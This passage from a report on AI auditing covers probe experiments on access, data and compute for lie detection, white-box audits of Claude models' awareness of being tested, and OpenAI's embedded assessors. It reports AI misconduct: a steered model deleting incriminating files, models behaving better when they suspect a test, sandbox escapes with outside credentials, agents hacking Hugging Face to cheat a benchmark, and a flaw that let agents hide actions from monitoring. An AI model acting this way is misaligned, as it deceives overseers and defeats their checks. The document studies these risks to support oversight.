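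"Compute" here means the size of the probe, not the GPU time available to the auditor. In the experiment on language models, the largest probe had only about 30,000 parameters per access level.

### Fairness gaps and swapped responses

The first task is to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves loans for 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, used 1,155 of them to train the probe and tested it on 253 others. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

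A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs. The benefit of a large probe may partly come from the experiment's design, since the probe's input grows with the number of queries, and with 100 queries the smallest probes had one neuron per layer. An auditor could also estimate the gap without training a probe, by subtracting one group's average output from the other's.

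In the second task, a developer receives a query and secretly returns the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and picked substitute inputs that flipped the prediction but left the classifier about equally confident. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a manipulated response above an honest one (AUROC), where 0.5 is again chance.

With only the prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over the numbers of queries and parameters, access to the raw score added 0.08, then the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05, for a total of roughly 0.69. The first layer is closest to the input and probably keeps details that later layers lose. Using more than about 100 queries per classifier helped little.

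How much access helps also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a simpler version of the task, the substitute was the nearest input with the opposite prediction. Such inputs usually lie close to the classifier's decision boundary and have raw scores near zero, so access to the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection. A developer who returns activations could swap them in a similar way, and a tester who receives only a list of active features would have little to check it against.

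### Lie detection in language models

The third task uses four open-weight language models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

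The table gives the average AUROC over the four models and all 64 runs, for the largest probe.

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.863 |
| + word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.904 |
| + the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| + five more hidden layers | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

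Most of the gain from access comes from the first hidden layer, and each further layer adds 0.01 or less on average. Probe size matters much less, since a probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

The first two rows probably underestimate what a tester could do without internals. The lies are wrong answers about well-known facts, so a tester could catch most of them with an encyclopedia or another language model. The probe could not do this because it received only a compressed count of each text's tokens, without their order. Access to the internals therefore probably helps less on this task than the table suggests.

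Other lies cannot be detected from the text alone. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can give the same answer when only one is lying, for example when both deny having a hidden goal. A tester then needs evidence beyond the reply, such as the model's activations or knowledge of its training.

### Reading one level curve

On Mistral, with the largest probe, 3,000 transcripts with the reply text and word probabilities give an average AUROC of 0.883. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output gives 0.884 with 180 transcripts. The 0.001 difference is well within the variation between runs, so the two bundles lie on the same level curve. A developer who refused to share that layer would have to make up for it with 3,000 labelled transcripts instead of 180, about 17 times as many.

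This exchange rate doesn't hold for every model, as a comparison of the two ends of the grid shows.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

On Gemma the two bundles are about equal. On Llama and Qwen, even 30 times as much data did not replace the hidden layer, and the gap on Qwen was large. The average over the four models also shows no such trade within the grid. Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can substitute for one another. That seems right for fairness gaps, where access added little. For lies it holds on some models, and for swapped responses no amount of data or compute made up for seeing only the prediction.

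How much data and compute can make up for less access also depends on the auditor's method. As a check, Goyal and colleagues ran plain logistic regression on the same inputs. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, it scored 0.892 on Mistral, slightly better than the neural probe. With the first hidden layer it scored 0.971, or 0.994 when it read the full activations instead of a version compressed to 256 numbers. Both bundles allow higher scores than the neural probes reached, so two bundles that match in the experiment might not match for a tester with better methods.

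### Lies the probe had not seen

The high scores in the first table are for the kind of lie the probes were trained to detect. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes, without retraining, on three other kinds. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, the model deliberately picks the wrong option on such a question. In the third, it describes itself in the opposite way from usual. The table shows how AUROC changed between reply text alone and full access, with 3,000 transcripts. The dataset doesn't include every kind of lie for every model.

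| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing the answer | 0.539 → 0.559 | 0.405 → 0.678 | 0.628 → 0.870 | – |
| Picks the wrong option | 0.411 → 0.492 | 0.455 → 0.471 | 0.530 → 0.743 | – |
| Misdescribes itself | 0.725 → 0.806 | – | – | 0.654 → 0.793 |

With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. Qwen's score dropped from 0.870 to 0.624 when the researchers kept only replies that denied knowledge, some of them honestly, so the probe had probably relied partly on whether the reply was a denial.

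More access or data sometimes lowered scores. On wrong-option lies, probes for Llama and Mistral scored highest with word probabilities (0.570 and 0.558) and fell to around chance when the probe also used hidden layers. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 at every access level that included hidden layers. Overfitting is the likely reason. The activations may carry traces of the system prompt used to elicit deception, and a probe can learn to recognise that instruction instead of the lie.

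The additional transcripts were also very similar. Each model had only about 300 training statements, and by 3,000 transcripts the probe had seen all of them, so the data axis mostly measures the effect of repetition. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on a much larger and more varied set of falsehoods, and detection outside the training setting improved as they added data. A tester negotiating for more data should therefore also ask for varied data.

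### Does this apply to coverage search?

The probes learn to recognise a known problem from labelled examples. Activation-guided red-teaming is meant to find problems that nobody has labelled yet, so it is risky to conclude from this experiment that one hidden layer near the output is enough for red-teaming.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the same distinction explains why SAEs did poorly on the 113 classification tasks described earlier but are useful for discovering concepts researchers could not have named. They cite successes such as finding which concepts predict engagement with news headlines and which ones a model represents while it does addition. Neither example is a search for failures, so the argument is a good reason to test coverage search separately but not evidence that coverage search works.

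The experiment's three axes also fit coverage search poorly. The queries came from a fixed set, but a coverage search chooses them adaptively. Goyal and colleagues mention adaptive querying as a resource that future work could vary. RACC and many SAEs use middle layers, but the results can't show whether a single middle layer would be enough, because every access level starts at the output and includes the levels before it. The scale leaves out gradients and weights. The finding that compute hardly matters applies to probes of up to 30,000 parameters per level, whereas a dictionary with 65,536 features for an 8-billion-parameter model has hundreds of millions.

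The framework could still be useful with a different score. Researchers could plant failures in an open model and define P(r) as the share that a tester finds with n prompts at access level ℓ. The levels could be, in order, replies alone, a reader model's features, concept scores and the model's own SAE features. If a failure occurs on one in 100,000 randomly drawn prompts, a tester would need about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. If choosing prompts by coverage made each one ten times as likely to trigger the failure, 30,000 would be enough, and access to the features would save 270,000 prompts. Nobody has measured that factor, and it could be close to one.

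### Using the results in a negotiation

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules for AI audits specify access, data and compute together for each audit objective, rather than access alone. They also see room for bargaining, because a developer who won't share internals might offer more data or compute. Their results come from three illustrative tasks, only one of which involves language models, and they don't claim the curves hold for other audits.

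Some agreements already combine these resources. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, one of its embedded assessors. The terms include models, training data, tools and compute. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. If Apollo knew how useful the withheld information would be for a given test, it could ask for something equally useful instead.

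A developer could use the fairness results to justify offering more queries and no internals for a fairness audit. For lie detection, it could share one hidden layer on a few hundred transcripts and keep the rest private, because the other layers added little. The probes also worked, with some loss of accuracy, on 256 numbers per reply, which the developer could compute itself and send instead of the full activations.

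A tester could reply that the lie results are about familiar lies, and that on Llama and Qwen extra transcripts did not make up for a missing layer. The tester could also point out that the extra transcripts in the experiment were labeled, and a larger query allowance helps much less if nobody can tell which replies are lies.

For a closed model, neither the developer nor an external tester knows how much data or compute would make up for reduced access until someone measures it. The measurement requires every level of access, so only the developer or an assessor working inside the company could do it. An external tester could ask for it before agreeing to accept data in place of access to internals, and could ask the developer to repeat it for each new model, since the four models in the experiment had very different curves.

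## Claude system cards: what the developer sees and what outside testers see

The comparisons so far used small classifiers, open models and models with planted flaws. For the leading commercial models, most of the public evidence about internals comes from the developers' system cards, which report the tests they ran on a model before release. Anthropic's cards for its Claude models make a good case study because they describe work with SAE features and steering, and some also include outside testers' findings on the same model.

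### Sonnet 4.5 from the inside

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes what the company believes was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model. The model's good behaviour in ordinary tests might not have carried over to real use, because as training went on the model remarked more and more often that it seemed to be in a test, and models that make such remarks rarely do anything harmful. Discarding the transcripts with such remarks would have solved this only if the model remarked on every test it recognised.

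The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). One feature is numbered 1,016,802, so the SAE probably has more than a million features. The SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, so the team could use it for all of them. They ran the same test sets through an early snapshot and the final model, averaged each feature's activation over all tokens, and ranked the features by how much that average had increased.

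The synthetic honeypot test set consists of invented scenarios that tempt the model into wrongdoing. The feature that increased most on it responds to fake or suspicious content. The same feature ranked first on a test of research sabotage, third on financial crime and fifth on blackmail. Features for machine-generated text, fiction and writing about AI safety also reached the top ten on some of these tests. On the honeypots, the team measured features only in the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests cannot have caused the increase. Features hardly changed on random pretraining-style documents. Changes on ordinary chat questions were large but mostly concerned chat formatting.

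The team used steering to test whether these features affect behaviour. They chose 14 directions that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were SAE features, and four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. While the model ran, they pushed its activations away from one direction at a time, at every token. The table shows the highest rate of misaligned actions that any direction produced, next to the rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

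| Test set | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions | Highest rate after steering | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

As a control, the team pushed away from ten random SAE features with the same strength. On the honeypots, this reduced remarks about tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so a strong push in an arbitrary direction is not enough to cause them. The top rates of 8 or 9 prompts in 100 are clearly above the control. Most other directions produced misaligned actions on five or fewer prompts, and a difference of one or two prompts is weak evidence for any single direction.

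One transcript suggests that the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The model played an assistant at a company and had the chance, during a maintenance window, to delete files that incriminated it. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. When the team steered it away from the "testing" direction, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier Claude models. This conclusion seems fair. The comparison with Sonnet 4 probably understates the improvement, because Sonnet 4 ran without steering, which might have raised its rate of misbehaviour too. But the team chose the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effects that didn't garble the output. They also could not rule out that some directions carry information about ethics as well as tests,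 or that steering damaged the model's reasoning. The rates are therefore much more useful as a sign that the effect exists than as an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

Another of the team's methods needs much less access. Logit diff amplification takes the raw scores that two models give to each possible next word and exaggerates the difference between them:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

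Setting α = 0 gives the new model, α = −1 gives the old one, and α = 1 doubles the differences between them. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about tests more frequent, and often earlier in the reply. The method uses no activations, but the tester needs word scores from both models.

### What the outside testers of Sonnet 4.5 had

The UK AI Security Institute received a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception and scheming, also received one. According to Charnock and colleagues, each had less than a week. Anthropic printed both organisations' summaries in the model's system card and acknowledged that the testers had written them on fairly short notice.

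The institute found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation, without prompting, in 16.6% of scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when asked directly to classify scenarios as tests or real use, the model did about as well as earlier models. It also acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1.

Apollo could read the reasoning text that the model wrote before its answers. This text referred unambiguously to an evaluation in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The model deceived strategically in 0% of cases, while comparison models did so in up to 12%, depending on the task. In at least some tests, the model behaved more honestly when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, so Apollo could not rule out that this suspicion partly explained the low deception rate.

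Anthropic's steering experiments addressed Apollo's doubt. Neither outside account mentions activations or features. A tester who has only outputs and reasoning text can compare transcripts that mention a test with transcripts that don't, but cannot remove the model's suspicion and see what changes. The outside results still helped Anthropic. Because the institute had found no better recognition on direct questions, Anthropic inferred that the ability to recognize tests had probably existed early in post-training and that further training had made it more prominent.

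In behavioural tests, the rate of these remarks ranged from 10% on the financial crimes test to 100% on research sabotage. Anthropic's automated auditor found remarks or refusals of this kind in about 13% of transcripts from invented scenarios. So the 16.6% and 58% figures are compatible, and the difference probably reflects how contrived each organisation's scenarios looked.

The two outside summaries take up about two pages. The white-box part takes up 26, according to a count in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, a LessWrong discussion. Page counts are a poor measure of quality, but they are a rough guide to how much each side could do in the time it had.

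### The cards of 2026

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used SAE features together with activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how some features lead to others and finally to the output. The model mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 had, but according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, internal and external analysis suggests it can often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Its remarks about tests had become a worse measure of whether it recognized them, so testers who rely on those remarks were worse off than a year earlier.

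According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 4b*, the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview again includes white-box analyses. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goal. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. This matters for the remedy because a model that doesn't recognise an action as transgressive needs different training from one that does and acts anyway. Testers could rarely tell which kind of model they had from its replies alone.

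Mythos and Fable are two versions of the same model, and Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, dated 1 September, raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do by themselves, tested how far that model could automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later, also cites external testing to support its conclusion on AI research. The UK AI Security Institute, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, reported that Opus 5's cyber performance was broadly similar to that of Mythos 5 but modestly worse. These outside results all concern what the models can do, which testers can measure from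 outputs if they have enough time and few enough filters.

Anthropic announced its newest release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could complete most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

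The drop from 39% to 3.1% within half a year could come from better conduct, better recognition of the test, or some of each. Both 5.2 versions expressed suspicion of being in an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic could try to separate these explanations with the method it used on Sonnet 4.5, steering the model away from suspicion and rerunning the scenarios. An outside tester with only outputs and reasoning text could make the sandbox more realistic, but would have to guess whether it was realistic enough.

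### What other developers share

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access the company gives external testers. By default, they get models that are ready for public release, and OpenAI gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, testers received early checkpoints, selected results from OpenAI's own evaluations, and versions with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought (its reasoning text), which helped them look for sandbagging and scheming.

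OpenAI was more specific in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The survey listed types of technical access, from an ordinary interface up to reading and writing activations or weights. The deepest type OpenAI reported was an interface to a "helpful-only" or base model, meaning one without filters or training to refuse harmful requests. It did not select access to the fine-tuning interface or to activations. The longest continuous access it reported giving testers lasted more than two weeks. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported more than three weeks with the safety filters switched off, and xAI had commissioned no outside testing before release.

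The broadest access came in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning text for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. METR has also tested Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents in an embedded exercise that an Anthropic employee proposed.

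| Testers | Model | Time | Deepest access described |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot | Under a week | Outputs |
| Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot | Under a week | Reasoning text |
| OpenAI's external testers | o3 | Over two weeks at most | Version without refusal training or filters |
| Several of OpenAI's testers | GPT-5 | Not stated | Reasoning text |
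| METR | Internal models of four developers | Four-week window | Raw reasoning text and non-public information |

None of these rows includes activations, and Charnock and colleagues count even access to the reasoning text as black-box.

Surveys of the field from January 2026 describe the same pattern. Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports and found that external evaluators often get only black-box access, usually for days rather than weeks. Brundage and colleagues wrote that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers sometimes give deeper access, typically under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Grey-box access to activations and white-box access were therefore exceptions at best, at least until OpenAI's agreements with embedded assessors in November 2026.

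### Why the work moves inside

The Sonnet 4.5 audit used several things that only Anthropic had. The ranking of features compared an early snapshot with the final model, while the outside testers received only late snapshots. The dictionary was trained on activations that only Anthropic could generate, and Gemma Scope shows roughly how much compute and storage such training takes. Steering required the weights. Anthropic's staff also used automated summaries of a substantial share of the model's late-training output to check whether similar remarks had appeared there.

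These advantages also make one another more useful. Once a team has a dictionary that works across snapshots, analysing the next snapshot takes little extra effort. Outside access has to be arranged again for each model, with security checks, a contract and people to supervise it. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may lack staff with the expertise or time to set up the safeguards. They also mention the risk that evaluators who work with several companies will carry knowledge from one to another. A developer close to a release date can therefore easily conclude that its own interpretability team will get answers sooner.

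Even when secrecy isn't an obstacle, outside testers may lack the compute to run an experiment themselves. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the major labs could run such experiments, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

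Models that recognise tests add to the pressure, because the less a model reveals its suspicions in its outputs, the less a behavioural test shows and the more a developer has to rely on the model's internals. Outside testers lose most from this because they depend on behavioural tests. Nobody has measured how far the balance has shifted towards internals, and the auditing games described earlier are a reason for caution, since good black-box tools often did as well as white-box ones or better. But the models in those games had quirks to hide, and the auditors didn't have to ask whether a model was behaving well only because it had noticed it was being tested.

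### Faster fixes, fewer checks

A team inside the company that sees a "fake content" feature rising during post-training can rewrite the test scenarios or change the training before release, while an outside team that gets the finished model a week before launch can mostly only report what it finds. Anthropic suggests repeating such experiments so that findings from internals improve the behavioural tests. Outside testers can also use some of the developers' tools. The UK AI Security Institute built some of its Sonnet 4.5 scenarios on an early version of Anthropic's auditing program, which Anthropic was preparing to release as open source.

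That helps the institute test faster, but it also means the outside check shares some of the developer's assumptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, raises the same concern about the card's evaluators. They come largely from the model family under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some of the card's conclusions are stated more confidently than its methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

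Readers also have to accept the developer's choices. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic chose the layer, the 14 directions, the steering strength and the test sets, and excluded transcripts that a classifier had marked as garbled. These choices are reasonable, but another team might have made different ones and found a higher or lower rate than 8–9%. Outsiders cannot rerun the experiment to check. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that two measures of how often that model mentions tests disagreed, and that Anthropic trusted its own result over the one from Petri. Anthropic may well have been right, but only it could fully examine the evidence behind the decision.

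To its credit, Anthropic published results that make its own model look worse, including the steering rates, and it had no obligation to run the experiment. But readers can learn little from this about what any developer leaves out, because they can judge only the experiments that a card describes.

Contracts limit what outside testers can report. OpenAI requires them to submit publications for review and approval, and it said in the Future of Life Institute's survey that it has the final say on what goes into its system cards. Its sample contract treats the outputs of non-public models as confidential, including results from snapshots that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. A tester who found that an early checkpoint behaved worse than the final model could therefore need permission to publish the comparison.

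METR's arrangement was better in one respect, because the four companies had no right to approve its industry-wide report. But each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and could have that information redacted or made anonymous. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. It also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, but it depends on developers for access and free use of their models.

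Even when outside testers publish their findings, the developer decides what follows from them, including whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave METR an early version that was better at AI research than the one it released, which made the test more cautious. A few days before thezvi wrote about the card, METR had published an estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats a sustained doubling as the level to look for. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently place the new model below its threshold for automated research. But the estimate refers to a later internal model, so it does not settle whether Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold.

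## OpenAI's embedded assessors

In the first half of 2026, METR had the broadest outside access to the leading closed models, but it could read nothing deeper than their raw reasoning text. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in July OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. On 16 November, after months of pressure, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, external testers who work inside the company and on its systems for an agreed time. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, which is closer to activation-guided testing than anything the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 did.

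### Six days at OpenAI

The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach on OpenAI's premises. They had planned to spend two days there. Reuters reports that the work took six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. The team had three people, and Mother Jones reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

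METR published the findings on 26 August. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said they had cut nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Any investigator who needs the developer's permission to return has the same reason to be cautious in what they publish.

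In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, the two nonprofits each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors the company's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices it issued to them never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this.

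Access to the code probably explains much of this success, since a tester who could only prompt a model would have little chance of finding a gap in the software that monitors it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the two groups were not free to disclose the redactions.

### The September pledges

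In September, Anthropic said it would give embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, letting them observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

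A promise of employee-like access matters for activation-guided testing because it can cover activations even if the contract doesn't mention them. An OpenAI researcher who studies features can save activations and train a dictionary on them, as OpenAI's staff did for GPT-4o, and an outsider with the same access could do this too. If the contract instead lists resources one by one, the outsider gets activations only if they are on the list.

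Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture was already its business partner, through a joint group created by a late-2025 deal. In an open letter, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

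### Who controls the findings

By early October, the developers were negotiating how much of this independence evaluators would get. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over publications because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

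Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. Faculty, which will be the first to be embedded, may therefore have less freedom than METR. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions, which would improve on the terms of the summer's monitoring exercise.

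The companies also discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at two developers at once. The second rule would protect secrets but remove one of the main benefits of outside testing. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a LessWrong post, argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, so an outside organisation can gather the experts in one place and spread their work over several developers. It also names the access this requires as a major obstacle. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which presumably require an assessor to wait before working for a competitor.

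Trade secrets are especially hard to separate from safety findings when the evidence comes from a model's internals. Suppose a tester finds a feature that makes a model behave better when a prompt looks like a test. The passages that activate this feature most strongly are the best evidence of what it represents, but they could also reveal the developer's training data to rivals.

### The four agreements

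OpenAI presented the November agreements as part of its commitments under the September White House accord and, as thezvi points out, did not mention Altman's pledge. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions of the four assessments with what the assessors and the press have published. "None named" means the published list of resources includes no activations, features or gradients.

| Assessor | Question | Models and records | Length | Publication | Internals |
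|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, flagged behaviour | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | None named |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests missed? | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Not stated | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | None named |
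| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | A handful of models with raw reasoning text, selected tests, many transcripts | Six weeks | Its own report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models | None named |
| Goodfire | What goes wrong inside models during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public | Yes |

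The checkpoints are the most promising item for studying internals. A tester who can load one of these saved copies and run their own code on it can compute every activation, whereas prompting alone returns only the model's replies. OpenAI describes METR's access as including "sampling" checkpoints, which usually means collecting a model's outputs. It also promises Apollo and Transluce tools and compute for independent testing, which could include more, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

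#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research will send six people to assess four claims about subversion, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first claim, the team can start from Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to want over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues.

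The fourth claim is the hardest to test without access to model internals. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and found signs that the model had recognised a test it never mentioned. With reasoning text alone, Apollo could check whether OpenAI's monitors catch subversion that a model writes about, but would struggle to judge how much a model leaves unwritten.

Apollo's disclosure terms are unusually clear. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can publicly report the refusal.

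#### Transluce

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, is due to start in early December. It will examine which kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI's alignment tests cover, and a feature dictionary could help with this. Transluce may use some of its own tools, and it could in principle run OpenAI's test prompts through an open reader model and count the features they activate. That would show how varied the tests are, but not how much of OpenAI's own model they activate.

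Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If it asked for activations, the public would at least learn whether OpenAI agreed.

OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff before they start. The agreement forbids Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models, although Transluce will have access to at least one. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access or redactions. The committee will therefore find out if an unreleased model does worse than the released ones, but the public will not. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about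 eight weeks in early 2027.

### Goodfire's platform in OpenAI's training runs

Goodfire made the public sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Llama 3.3 70B that Jiang and colleagues used to compare chatbots' replies. Goodfire's *Announcing our 50m Series A* describes a team drawn partly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose researchers did pioneering work on SAEs.

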